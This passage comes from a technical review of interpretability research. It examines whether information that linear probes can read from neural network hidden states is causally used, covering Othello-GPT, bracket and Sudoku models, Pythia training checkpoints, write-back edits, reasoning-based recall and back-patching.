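To see why the labels matter, let m be +1 if a disc belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let t be +1 if Black is to move and −1 if White is. The disc is black when the product mt is +1. If the hidden state holds m and t along separate directions, a linear probe can read either, but no weighted sum of the two gives their product. A nonlinear probe can multiply them, which is why it succeeded with the original black/white labels. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) found that the linear black/white probe did no better than is possible from disc placements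 alone, without working out which discs had flipped.

The labels matter just as much for writing. To make a disc black, an edit has to push towards "mine" on Black's turns and towards "theirs" on White's. A constant "black" vector can't do both, so steering with it would fail even though the network represents the board and the edits above can change it. A failed edit along a linear direction may therefore mean that the researcher chose the wrong variable. The rules of Othello suggest a better one, since the legal moves depend on which discs belong to the player to move, but there are no such rules for a variable like honesty.

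### Where and how far the edits work

The predictions changed only when Nanda and colleagues edited enough layers, perhaps because later layers still had access to unedited information or reversed the edits. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) concludes more generally that one layer may be enough to read such a model of the board, but that controlling it may require editing several. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu also found that the network uses the linear board information only in certain layers and at certain game lengths.

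The layer where a probe reads the board most accurately is not always the best layer to edit. Baldwin (2024), in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, replaced the entire hidden state with one computed from the probe's weights and the board position from another game. In about 28,000 tests, the edit worked best after layers 4 and 5, although the probe was most accurate at layer 6. Smaller edits sometimes changed other squares too. In one example, changing the disc in a corner also changed its diagonal neighbour, because the probe's directions for the two squares were not at right angles.

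Baldwin also trained a network on games in which each player favoured one corner of the board. A probe identified the favoured corner with 99% accuracy, but a probe on a network not trained on such games reached 93%, because the discs already on the board reveal the favoured corner. Adding the first probe's direction only partly changed the trained network's preference, and adding it more strongly made all moves about equally likely.

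Here too, the angle between two probes poorly predicts whether one can replace the other for editing. *MetaOthello* (2026) trained networks on several variants of Othello at once. A probe for the classic rules could edit boards in a variant almost as well as the variant's own probe, even when the two probes' weights were only moderately similar.

Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, found that squares with no influence on the current legal moves were still readable, though less accurately than the others. Such a square may matter later in the game, and the network applies the same weights at every move. So even if editing a variable doesn't change the output at one token, the network may use that variable at another.

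The result for chess is less favourable. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 chess networks with 86 million parameters each and concluded that the boards their probes decoded had no causal role in most of them. In one test, an opponent chose the legal moves that made the probe's decoded board as inaccurate as possible. A network that relied on that board should then have made more illegal moves. But in all 12 networks trained on random games, this opponent forced an illegal move less often than one that moved at random (54% versus 67% for one network).

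This doesn't contradict the Othello results, because the chess probes decode the board from the last layer, where the network may no longer use it. The opponent also chose moves rather than editing the hidden states directly, so it may have caused errors in the probe's output without disrupting whatever the network uses.

### Matching brackets

In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained two-layer transformers with at most about 138,000 parameters on strings of nested brackets such as ([{}]). A closing bracket must match the most recent bracket still open, which is called the top of the stack. They also studied depth (the number of open brackets) and distance (how far apart two brackets are in the tree of nested pairs).

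Their main measure was accuracy on pairs at least ten positions apart, which was above 98% before any edit. Removing the probe's directions for depth or distance hardly changed it. For distance, removing two probe dimensions had no measurable effect, while removing two random dimensions lowered accuracy by 20 points. Blocking attention from the closing bracket to the top of the stack lowered accuracy by 97 points, compared with 1.4 points for blocking attention to a random token.

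The networks clearly depend on attending to the right bracket. The evidence that they don't use depth or distance is weaker, because Sharma and colleagues tested different variables with different kinds of edit. A probe can also read the top of the stack from the residual stream with 100% accuracy, but removing that probe's direction had a far smaller effect than blocking attention. If Sharma and colleagues had tested all three variables only by removing directions, they might have concluded that the networks barely use the top of the stack either.

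This may be because the probes read hidden states at the end of the final block, after attention has already retrieved the matching bracket. Removing a direction after that point can't affect where the network attended. When Sharma and colleagues instead removed the probe's directions from the queries and keys, the vectors that determine where a token attends, attention to the right bracket fell by 78 to 89 percentage points. They infer that these directions help direct attention. However, that edit removed 8 to 32 dimensions in a network with 64, and they compared it with the residual-stream ablation rather than with removing random directions.

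Distance is also only weakly readable. The probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.35 with the true values, but a larger squared error than always guessing the average would give.

### Sudoku and mazes

*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* studies the hierarchical reasoning model, the 27-million-parameter network whose probe directions mattered no more than random ones. The network refines two internal states over 16 steps, a high-level state that changes slowly and a low-level state that changes quickly. At the last step, linear probes could tell whether the network's path through a maze was valid, with 96% accuracy from the high-level state and 92% from the low-level state.

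Probes were similarly accurate on the low-level and high-level states, but transplants showed that the two states had different roles. Replacing the low-level state with one from another maze, at any step from the fourth on, lowered the share of valid paths by 43 to 56 percentage points. Replacing the high-level state had little effect until the final step, when it lowered the share by 26 points.

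In Sudoku, probes detected repeated digits in a row, column or box with about 88% accuracy. Since a repeat follows from the digits, it may be readable as a by-product of the solution even if the network never checks for it. The study also used a sparse autoencoder to look for directions with more influence than the probes' directions, but removing the 50 most active features lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, compared with 3.4 points for 50 random features.

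### An attempt at the whole chain

In *Located but Not Releasable*, Xun (2026) tried to detect when a network needs correcting, locate where to edit it, and correct its answers. The network has 25.7 million parameters and answers questions about invented worlds. Each prompt lists observations of two quantities, X and Y, and the network has to predict what Y would be if someone set X to a given value. In some worlds, a confounder makes X and Y rise together even though raising X lowers Y. In new worlds of this kind, the network's answers follow this correlation, although Xun had earlier found that probes could decode the causal structure from its hidden states.

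Xun fixed the thresholds and the wording of the possible conclusions before collecting the data, which rules out choosing a convenient standard afterwards.

To locate the information, Xun measured the slope of the network's answers, meaning how much its answer for Y changes when X rises by one. Zeroing the observations inside the network shifts this slope. Transplanting hidden states at the observation tokens in two middle layers reproduced 89% of the shift on average, and transplants at the other tokens reproduced much less. Only 48 of the 608 worlds Xun screened were eligible for this test. The 89% is a share of the difference between two behaviours of the network, so it doesn't measure how close the answers came to the true effect.

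The detector was a linear probe meant to trigger the edit only in worlds that needed it. It passed calibration on 40 worlds. On new data, it fired for about 7% of the answers in ordinary worlds and none of the 2,400 answers in confounded ones, so the output in the confounded worlds was identical to that of the unedited network. Xun at first attributed this result to a harmful edit and found the real cause only by checking individual records. Anyone who uses such a trigger should count how often it fires on the cases it is meant for.

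Xun then removed the detector and edited every prompt. The added vector was the average hidden state of the observation tokens with the evidence zeroed, minus their average with the evidence intact. This is a difference of means within one prompt, not a probe's weight vector. To score the result, Xun fitted a line to the 50 confounded test worlds:

slope of the network's answers = a × true effect + b.

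A perfect network would have a = 1 and b = 0. Xun's target was a b of at most 0.08.

| Strength of the edit | a | b | b/a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.824 | 0.382 | 0.46 |
| 0.5 | 0.677 | 0.311 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 0.572 | 0.264 | 0.46 |

Xun describes b as moving in the right direction but stopping far short of the target. The last column, which is not in the paper, suggests a less favourable reading. The edit reduced a and b by the same proportion, so at full strength it multiplied the whole line by about 0.69. If the true effect is −0.3, the line gives a slope of +0.13 before the edit and +0.09 after it, both with the wrong sign. An edit that made the network give the same answer to every question would also bring b to zero and meet its target.

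The individual worlds support this reading. Among the 27 worlds with a negative true effect, the number of answers with the wrong sign fell from 25 to 21. But the count leaves out slopes within 0.05 of zero, so shrinking every slope toward zero could produce the same fall. In Xun's paired test of correctness, one world improved and one got worse.

Xun's evidence is too narrow to support the conclusion that no linear edit at this location can bring out the causal answer. Xun tried only two strengths, and a transplant is also an addition, since replacing h with a donor state is the same as adding the donor state minus h. The additions that reproduced 89% of the shift used a separate vector for each token, while the failed edit used one average vector for all tokens, which discards any differences between them. Computing a new vector for each prompt instead of using a fixed one made almost no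 difference.

Even this comparison is imperfect, because the two tests used different measures and different selections of worlds. In an earlier stage of the study, zeroing the evidence had too small an effect to measure in 39 of 50 worlds. If the final test set was similar, a perfect transplant would also have changed few answers. The results come from one network and one author, and Xun suggests only the general pattern might carry over to other models.

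### From small models to large ones

A small network can disprove a general rule, such as the rule that networks must use whatever a linear probe can read from them, but it can't show how often the rule fails in large models. The bracket and Sudoku results are more credible as general warnings because larger models show similar gaps between readable and usable information, as with phrase boundaries in BERT and birth years in Llama.

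The success with Othello is harder to generalise because all the training games follow the same rules, the board determines every legal move, and researchers knew which labels to try. Model size alone does not seem to be the obstacle. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and found that all of them learned the layout of the board. But these models were also trained on one game, and learning the layout does not show that edits would work as well as they do in Othello-GPT.

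Specific mechanisms may differ even between two runs of the same small network. Sharma and colleagues also trained their architecture on simple English sentences in which a verb had to agree with its subject. In three of four runs, blocking one attention link in the second layer reduced accuracy to chance. In the fourth, accuracy fell to chance only when they blocked the first layer as well.

None of these studies shows that writing decoded information back into a model can correct its output. The Othello edits start from correct predictions, and Xun's edit starts from wrong answers but does not correct them. Li and colleagues also trained a version of Othello-GPT on championship games, and its top prediction is illegal 5.17% of the time. An experimenter could test write-back directly by decoding the board in those cases, writing it back and checking whether the top prediction becomes legal.

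The probes would have to improve first. In this network, the nonlinear probes misread 9.4% of the squares at the best layer, or about six per board, so writing back the decoded board could introduce new mistakes. Labelling the squares "mine" and "theirs" might help, but the network may not represent the board consistently at all. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) cites work by Vafa and colleagues, who found that a network trained on championship games could accept a move after one opening and reject it after another that leads to the same board.

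## When readability and causal effect appear during training

Researchers usually test a network only after training has finished. With checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training, they can see whether a variable becomes readable and writable at the same time. A delay between the two might explain why some readable variables never affect the output.

### Six Pythia models at eight checkpoints

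*Lagged Coupling* covers six Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters. Xun, who also wrote the study on invented worlds, tested each model at eight checkpoints between step 1,000 and the final step, 143,000. The prompts came from four task families. One contrasts answer formats, one adds distracting cues, one sets the right answer against a habit the model has learned, and one adds related but wrong structure.

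The study uses three measures:

- *Internal readability* is the AUROC of a logistic probe on the hidden state.
- *Output information* is the AUROC of the model's own answer score, which is the logit of a designated answer minus the highest other logit.
- *Causal effect* is the average change in the answer score when the experimenter adds the probe's direction, as a vector of length one, to the hidden state. Xun subtracted the average effect of random directions of the same length and divided by their standard deviation.

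Internal readability was at least 0.99 at every size from the first checkpoint on. Output information started near chance in most models and grew over much of training:

| Model | Step 1,000 | Step 8,000 | Step 32,000 | Step 143,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0.647 | 0.527 | 0.607 | 0.711 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.534 | 0.621 | 0.791 | 0.968 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.569 | 0.570 | 0.875 | 0.896 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.524 | 0.561 | 0.752 | 0.909 |

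The table gives little support for Xun's conclusion that larger models express the answer later. The smallest of the four models ends up lowest, and the 6.9B model is ahead of the 2.8B model at step 32,000.

The causal effect was within two standard deviations of the effect of random directions in 43 of the 48 combinations of model size and checkpoint. Of the other five effects, four were negative and occurred in the first 2,000 steps. The fifth was positive and appeared in the 12B model at step 8,000, but it had disappeared by step 16,000.

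Xun fixed two hypotheses before collecting the data, and the results were inconclusive for both. The first was that the onset of control shifts with model size, but the 95% interval for the slope included zero (−0.60 to +0.87). The second was that progress follows a consistent trend over training, which held for three of the six sizes. A replication on two sizes of OLMo-2, another open model family, found smaller effects in the same direction. Under Xun's rules, results from fewer than three sizes could be rated "weak" at most.

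Xun also reports that readability came first in all 11 cases. This count adds little evidence about the order because it includes only cases that reached their milestones in the expected order. Readability was also near its maximum at the first checkpoint, so the measurements could not have shown anything appearing before it.

### What an untrained network already shows

Readability is so high after 1,000 steps that the probe may be reading only a surface property of the prompt rather than something the model has worked out. Xun checked that the probes worked on held-out items but reports no probes on untrained networks, on the prompt's tokens alone or with shuffled labels. The tasks contrast answer formats, so the wording may reveal the label. If it does, there is little reason to expect the probe's direction to affect the answer.

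*The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization* (Gomezjurado Gonzalez, 2026) shows why these baselines matter. Transformers were trained to halve even numbers, and to triple odd numbers and add one. A linear probe could read the input's remainder after division by 8 as accurately from a network with random weights as from a trained one, because in base 8 the remainder is the last digit. The probe did better on the trained network only for features that combine several digits, such as the first digit of the result.

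*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can report changes to their own hidden states. The researchers added a large vector to the hidden states of one of nine sentences and asked OLMo 3 32B which sentence had changed. Early in training, a probe identified the sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model's answers were at chance (11.1%). By the end of training, the model was right 89.6% of the time. But the probe already scored 37.2% before any training, compared with 11.3% with shuffled labels, so random weights alone carry some of the information forward. The final gap between the probe and the model also depended on the layer. When the researchers added the vector at layer 6 instead of layer 0, the trained model was right only 37.7% of the time.

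A gap between probe and output accuracy can also arise because the two are measured differently. Billa (2026), in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, compared probes with outputs in small transformers just before they learned various tasks. In the smallest model, the probe was right on 76% of the tokens in multiplication answers, while the model got 44% of whole answers right. If errors on different digits were independent, 76% accuracy per digit would give a correct three-digit answer 44% of the time.

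*Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for a real delay. It studied prompts such as "The keys to the cabinet", where the next word should be "are", not "is". By training step 512, a probe on Pythia-6.9B's last hidden state identified the subject as singular or plural almost perfectly, but the model's choice of verb was at chance. Probes on the prompt's tokens alone also stayed near chance, so the model had computed information that those probes could not get from the tokens.

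### An unembedding that is still learning

He and colleagues attribute part of this delay to the unembedding, which the network has to learn along with the hidden states. In three Pythia models, the unembedding changed most between about step 512 and step 1,600.

A test of the explanation used models with 31 million parameters that differed only in how fast the unembedding learned. The task was to predict how common the next word is. With the slowest unembedding, the gap between probe and output closed by step 2,048 rather than step 1,024. Each model was trained only once.

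The unembedding can't be the whole explanation even for verbs. He and colleagues also applied the unembeddings of other intermediate checkpoints to the hidden states from step 512, and the best of them was still at chance. The hidden states therefore had to change before any of these unembeddings could express the subject's number.

A slow unembedding also explains little of the delay in *Lagged Coupling*, where output information kept growing long after step 1,600.

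### A very small edit

Xun added a vector of length one, which is probably short compared with the hidden states. If the typical coordinate in the 12B model were 0.5, its hidden states of 5,120 numbers would have a length of about 36. The largest effect in the study was 0.016 logits, a fiftieth of the gap between "red" and "blue" in Lena's story. Random vectors typically changed the score by about 0.03 logits in the two largest models. Even the two significant results for the 12B model are therefore doubtful by Xun's own rule for what the method can resolve.

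Xun reports that the effect stayed flat at every strength tested, which is evidence against the edits being too weak. But Xun tried only one kind of edit, along the probe's weights at one place. In the two-coordinate network described earlier, that kind of edit has no effect at any strength, even though the network uses the variable and other edits control it. Xun accepts that the result does not show that steering is impossible.

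The count of 43 also makes the early results look more neutral than they are. At steps 1,000 and 2,000, all 12 effects are negative. The tests are not fully independent, but a direction with no influence would rarely produce this pattern. Early in training, the probe's direction probably affected the output slightly, but in the opposite way to what was intended.

To explain the weak effects, Xun compares them with the typical size of the hidden state's component along the probe's direction, which grew from 0.038 to 2.16 during training in the 12B model. Xun divides the effect of the edit by this size, gets about 0.1%, and concludes that the model uses the variable less and less. But the ratio falls whenever the component grows, even if the model's sensitivity to it stays the same. Multiplying the effect per unit by the component's size gives a better estimate of what the component contributes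 to the output. At the last checkpoint, adding one unit changed the score by about 0.002 logits, so a component of 2.16 contributes about 0.005. This contribution is tiny, but its size doesn't show that the model's use of the variable declined during training.

She, Li and colleagues (2025) studied how steering develops during training in *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?*, although *Lagged Coupling* describes this as unmeasured. At each checkpoint of a model with 7 billion parameters, they fitted a direction for anger and added it at ten layers. This had no notable effect until about 68% of the way through training, when the replies quickly became angrier. The model could write angrily on request before then. However, the directions fitted in the first half of training resembled noise, so steering may have been delayed because the method had not found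 a usable direction, rather than because the model did not respond to one. The researchers lightly fine-tuned every checkpoint before testing it and used ChatGPT to rate the anger.

### Write-back during training

Ravulapalli and Chadha also used Pythia models, but they paired entities with tasks at random, so the format of a prompt couldn't reveal the answer. Probe accuracy in a middle layer rose gradually during training in the 1B, 1.4B and 6.9B models and stayed near the guessing rate of 17% in the two smallest.

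A second version of the experiment used every public checkpoint of Pythia-1.4B. The probe's accuracy rose from 26% to 97%, while the model's own accuracy reached 61%. The researchers found no delay between the start of the two rises, but they could not date the start of the probe's rise because its accuracy was already above the guessing rate at the first checkpoint. The main difference in this task was that the model's accuracy levelled off lower than the probe's.

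They also tested write-back by adding a vector that pointed from the model's answer to the answer the probe decoded and was half as long as the hidden state. They made no edit when the two answers agreed, and the method did not require the correct answer. At the final checkpoint, write-back raised accuracy on all test prompts from 32% to 75% in the 1.4B model and from 32% to 60% in the 6.9B model. At step 8,000, it slightly lowered accuracy in both. The final-checkpoint result is a clear success for write-back because it includes the answers the edit spoiled as well as those it corrected.

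To separate reading from writing, the researchers repeated the edit with the correct answer as its target. The table gives the share of the model's errors that each edit corrected:

| Model | Step | Towards the correct answer | Towards the probe's answer | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 1,000 | 3% | 1% | 2% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 8,000 | 80% | 19% | 4% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 143,000 | 89% | 64% | 8% |
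| Pythia-6.9B | 1,000 | 13% | 8% | 2% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 8,000 | 46% | 16% | 3% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 143,000 | 87% | 55% | 8% |

The first two edits are identical when the probe is right, so any difference between them must come from prompts where it is wrong. In the 1.4B model at step 8,000, they differ by 61 percentage points, so the probe must have been wrong on at least 61% of the model's errors. At that checkpoint, an experimenter who knew the right answer could usually write it into the output, even though the probe usually could not decode it. This is the opposite of the order in *Lagged Coupling*.

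Ravulapalli and Chadha did not record the probe's target for each prompt, so it is unclear why write-back improved. In the 1.4B model, better decoding probably explains most of the gain after step 8,000, because edits towards the correct answer improved only from 80% to 89%. In the 6.9B model, the edits themselves also became much more effective. The comparison across checkpoints is imperfect because the edited layer changed between them. An edit towards the correct answer may also work even if the model has not stored the pairing.

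The results still narrow the possible explanations for the null effects in *Lagged Coupling*, because they show that edits built from probe weights can strongly change the output of Pythia models, at least on a different task and with longer vectors that depend on the item.

Later training can also make an existing probe less accurate. While OLMo 3 7B was being trained to code with reinforcement learning, the accuracy of a probe fitted at the start fell from 86% to 71%. Probes refitted at each checkpoint fell only to 79%. Anyone using write-back would therefore need to retest the probe after each model update.

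### Weights that read and weights that write

Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning*, looked at the weights themselves. Attention's query and key matrices read from the residual stream, while the output matrices of the attention and MLP modules write to it. For any such matrix, the gradient of the training loss is a sum over tokens,

Σ δₜaₜᵀ,

where aₜ is the matrix's input for token t and δₜ is the gradient of the loss with respect to its output. For a matrix that reads, the residual stream enters through aₜ. Its gradient therefore follows the directions in which hidden states are large, whatever the training objective. For a matrix that writes, the residual stream enters through δₜ, so the gradient follows the directions in which a change would affect the loss.

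Ruscio and Thompson measured how much of a weight matrix, or of a change to it, lies in a chosen set of 50 directions, as a ratio to the amount expected from a random orientation. For the writing matrices, they chose the directions that the unembedding amplifies most. In Pythia-410M, this ratio was 1.00 at step 16, rose to 2.52 at step 1,000 and fell to 1.30 by the end of training. They also compared 14 fine-tuned models with their base versions. The changes to the reading matrices had an average ratio of 2.08 for the strongest directions in their input, while the changes to the writing matrices had a ratio of only 1.10 for the directions that the unembedding amplifies most, close to the random value of 1.

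This suggests one way for a variable to become readable without affecting the output. Once the hidden states vary strongly along a direction, later updates to the reading matrices tend to favour that direction. But the writing matrices connect the variable to the answer only if this lowers the training loss, and a researcher may probe for a variable that rarely helps to predict the next word. This explanation is still a hypothesis, because Ruscio and Thompson did not track any particular variable.

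The timing is also evidence against a simple version of the hypothesis, in which variables that don't become connected to the output during an early period stay disconnected. In *Lagged Coupling*, output information grew most after step 8,000, when the ratio for the writing matrices in Pythia-410M was already falling. Also, the difference between two answers, such as "blue" and "red", may lie outside the unembedding's 50 strongest directions.

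Late training can still change what the model writes. When Ruscio and Thompson fine-tuned only the writing matrices, the loss fell by 0.244, almost as much as when they fine-tuned all the matrices (0.248). It fell by 0.205 when they fine-tuned only the reading matrices.

In other cases the connection exists but is too weak to determine the answer. At the last checkpoint of Pythia-1.4B, Ravulapalli and Chadha found 225 errors on which the probe was right. In 78 of them, the model gave the correct answer a probability of at least one in six among the six candidates, compared with 11 of 75 at step 1,000. In many of these cases, the variable may well have been reaching the output, but another answer had a higher probability, as "red" does over "blue" in Lena's story.

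## Other routes from hidden state to answer

Experimenters can also get the information a probe decodes into the answer without editing hidden states along the probe's readout direction. They can use the probe to choose among answers the model has already written, give the model more computation, retrain it, or translate its hidden states into text. Some of these methods rely on the model itself to correct the answer and others rely on an external component, which affects what one can conclude about the model from a corrected answer.

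### Letting the probe choose

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman and colleagues also used their probe to choose one of the 1,000 sampled answers to each question. The table compares this with other ways of choosing, with results averaged over their three models.

| How the answer was chosen | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The model's default answer, without sampling | 21.2% |
| A random sample | 13.3% |
| The most frequent sample | 22.0% |
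| The sample with the highest probability | 22.3% |
| The sample with the highest probe score | 23.7% |
| The same, with the reference answer added if it was missing | 32.0% |
| A perfect judge | 44.3% |

Choosing answers with the probe gains 2.5 points over the default answer, a 12% relative improvement. Choosing by probability alone gains 1.1 points, so the hidden states probably account for only about half of the improvement. Their share may be even smaller, because the comparison leaves out P(True), the output score that had ranked answers best.

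A large gap between how well the probe and the output can rank doesn't guarantee a large gain here. Gemma had the widest gap of the three models but gained only 1.0 point, while Llama had the narrowest and gained 3.3 points.

The probe picked a correct answer for about half of the questions whose samples included one. Adding the reference answer to the samples by hand raised accuracy by another 8 points, because the probe sometimes ranks it first even though the model almost never generates it. This happens on 7.2% of the questions by a strict count, which includes only questions where no sample was correct and the reference answer had a probability below 1%.

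Adding the reference answer to the candidates requires already knowing it. But for some questions, the candidates could come from elsewhere, such as a list of all bus manufacturers. The model would then supply only the hidden states, and the outside classifier would choose the answer. Even when the candidates are sampled answers, the model never uses the information that the probe decodes.

### Facts that a model stores but doesn't recall

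Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, looked for unexpressed knowledge using only models' behaviour, without probes or hidden states. They used 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as that the band Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club, and distinguished whether a model had stored a fact from whether it could recall it.

To test storage, they gave the model the Wikipedia text up to the point where the answer would appear. The model had to complete the sentence or answer a question about it. They counted a fact as *encoded* if more than half of the model's gradable responses on at least one of these tasks were correct. Thinking (intermediate reasoning before the answer) was turned off.

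In the recall test, the model answered four questions without seeing the passage. The answer to two of them was the entity that comes later in the text (the club, for example). The other two reversed the question, so the answer was the earlier entity (the band). The model counted as knowing the fact only if more than half of its responses to each question were correct.

The strongest models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, encoded 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall a quarter to a third of them without thinking. In models trained to think before answering, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that were encoded but not directly known, and at most 20% of those that were not encoded.

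Part of the gap between storage and recall comes from how the two are defined. If a model had a 90% chance of passing each of the six tasks, independently of the others, it would pass at least one of the two storage tasks for 99% of the facts, but all four recall questions for only 66%. It would then appear unable to recall about a third of the facts it stores, even though it did equally well on every task.

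Separate scores for the two directions are therefore more informative. With thinking turned off, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the encoded facts when asked directly and 74% when asked in reverse. In multiple-choice versions, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones for any of the 13 models. This suggests that the models had stored the link between the two entities but had trouble producing the answer when asked in reverse.

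Calderon and colleagues also conclude that thinking helps most where recall is weakest. In Gemini 3 Pro, thinking raised recall of facts from rarely visited Wikipedia pages by 20.1 points, from 63.3%, and of facts from popular pages by 11.3 points, from 84.6%. But the model had more room to improve on the rare facts. Thinking recovered 55% of the rare facts the model had missed without it, and 73% of the popular ones.

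A second round of questions without thinking would strengthen the comparison between encoded and non-encoded facts. Some facts would cross the 50% threshold by chance in such a round, and encoded facts are probably more often close to the threshold. However, chance is unlikely to explain a recovery rate of 40–65%, and answers were more consistent when the models used thinking.

In this method the model produces the answer itself, so a trained probe can't have supplied it. But the experiment doesn't show where or when the information became available. A fact that appears after a page of reasoning might not have been readable from the hidden states at the end of the question.

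### What the extra tokens contribute

Thinking could help because the model computes for longer or because the text it writes contains useful clues. To separate these explanations, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to the same length, and had the model answer again.

| | SimpleQA-Verified | EntityQuestions |
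|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 20.6% | 45.7% |
| Repeated filler | 26.2% | 55.4% |
| Ordinary reasoning | 27.9% | 56.9% |

Both tests consist mainly of questions that need only one fact. Filler alone produced most of the gain in accuracy. Some of that gain could come from switching the model into its reasoning mode, but a single "Let me think." helped less than the repeated version, so the additional computation matters too. Adding more filler eventually stops helping, and on SimpleQA-Verified more than about 2,000 tokens of it made the results worse.

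The content of the reasoning mattered more when the researchers checked whether any of up to 100 attempts was right. They extracted the facts the model had recalled while reasoning, removed any that gave away the answer, and gave the model the rest as context with reasoning switched off. These facts helped more than filler of similar length. In one case, a list of the first nine kings of Nepal enabled the model to name the tenth.

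Recalling false facts can also lead a model to the wrong answer. On EntityQuestions, 71.1% of answers were right when all the recalled facts were correct, compared with 32.2% when at least one was false. Hard questions produce more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller difference remained in comparisons of attempts at the same question.

This suggests another way to choose among samples. Keeping only reasoning with correct facts would raise accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified from 27.9% to 31.3%. But in *Thinking to Recall*, a language model with web search judged the facts, so this gain depends on outside knowledge, unlike the gain from a probe.

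### Sending a state back to an earlier layer

A model can do more computation without generating more text. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, studied prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", which require the model to identify John Lennon and then recall Yoko Ono. The researchers suspected that models sometimes identify Lennon too late, in layers that no longer have the knowledge needed for the second step.

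To test this, they introduced back-patching. They recorded one token's hidden state at a late layer, ran the same prompt again and put the state into an earlier layer at the same token. The remaining layers then ran as usual, so some of them processed the same information a second time.

They tried this on questions that six models got wrong even though they could answer each step separately. At least one pair of layers gave the right answer for 32% to 66% of these questions, depending on the model and the token.

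That range is an upper limit on what back-patching could achieve in practice, because the researchers chose the layers for each question after seeing which ones worked. A model with 32 layers has almost 500 pairs of layers to choose from. If each pair had an independent 0.1% chance of producing the right answer, at least one would succeed on about 39% of questions. Biran and colleagues say that back-patching is not practical without a way to choose the layers in advance, and they expect step-by-step reasoning to work far better.

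Serval (2026), in *When Do Composition Errors Change Decisions?*, added a control. The task was weekday arithmetic in two steps, and the model was SmolLM3, which has 3 billion parameters. For the control, Serval patched in a state from another prompt with a different answer. After a search over 78 pairs of layers, the two best had these advantages over the control:

| Test | Layer 16 into 13 | Layer 19 into 10 |
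|---|---|---|
| First run, 210 questions used to select the pairs | +7.7 points | +1.4 points |
| Second run, 420 questions | +2.8 points | +8.8 points |
| Third run, the original 210 questions | +7.6 points | +1.4 points |
| Third run, 420 new questions | +8.6 points | −1.0 point |

Serval emphasises that the better pair changed between runs and concludes that effects of this size don't reliably show where the model computes the second step. Still, moving the state from layer 16 to layer 13 beat the control every time, so it probably has some effect, though it may not improve the model's accuracy much. In Serval's basic test, the unedited model answered 36% of two-step questions correctly, and accuracy with back-patching was 33% to 40% in the first two runs. Much of the advantage over the control could therefore come from the control lowering accuracy.

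The evidence is better for facts that a model has just learned. Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, fine-tuned models on new biomedical and academic facts. For example, a model learned which protein an embryo expresses and which drug targets that protein. It then had to say which drug targets the protein expressed in an embryo. The researchers copied the hidden states of the starting entity, here "embryo", from one layer to another within the same question.

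| Qwen2.5-3B, biomedical questions | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Recall of single facts | 99.7% |
| Combining two facts | 11.4% |
| Combining two facts, step-by-step reasoning | 28.8% |
| Combining two facts, states from an unrelated fact | 18.4% |
| Combining two facts, the question's own states moved to another layer | 54.2% |

Here too, the researchers chose the best layers with hindsight. But states from an unrelated fact raised accuracy by only 7 points, compared with 43 for the question's own states. If the researchers chose the control's layers in the same way, that choice explains little of the gain.

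The reason for the gain is less certain. Dai and colleagues found that the most useful states came from either early or late layers and worked best when moved into the middle. Moving a late state back gives the model another pass through some layers, but moving an early state forward skips layers, so extra computation can't be the whole explanation. Dai and colleagues propose that fine-tuning stores facts in layers that don't feed the computation that combines them. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) instead explains back-patching as compensation for weak recall in the early layers.

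Back-patching has also helped with images. In *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025), moving image tokens' hidden states from late layers to earlier ones raised accuracy by 4.6 points on average. That closed about a third of the gap between questions asked with images and the same questions asked in text. The researchers applied similar patches to the text versions to check whether extra computation alone could explain the gain.

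*Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers* (2026) found that repeating a block of layers without other changes consistently made models worse, probably because the hidden states moved outside the range those layers normally receive.

In back-patching, all the knowledge comes from the model, but the experimenter chooses the layers. If that choice depends on the right answer, it can itself carry information about the answer. A probe could choose the layers instead, much as the probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* select useful states to transplant. The probe would need correct answers for training but not for new questions.

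### Retraining

Dai and colleagues also tried to build the relocation into the weights. While the model learned the new facts, they added a penalty for the distance between the entity's hidden state halfway through the network, h_mid, and its state three quarters of the way through, h_late:

loss = error on the single facts + λ‖h_mid − h_late‖² / ‖h_late‖².

Training changed only h_mid to reduce this penalty and treated h_late as a fixed target. Training included no questions that combined two facts, but accuracy on such questions nearly doubled in two Qwen2.5 models and rose by about a fifth in two Llama 3.2 models, with no patching at test time. Applying the same penalty between two late layers, or on the tokens before the entity, improved accuracy little or not at all.

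This supports the idea that the middle layers lacked something the later layers had. But the penalty was part of the training from the start, so the experiment shows how to teach a model facts in a more usable form, not how to help it use facts it has already learned in a less usable one.

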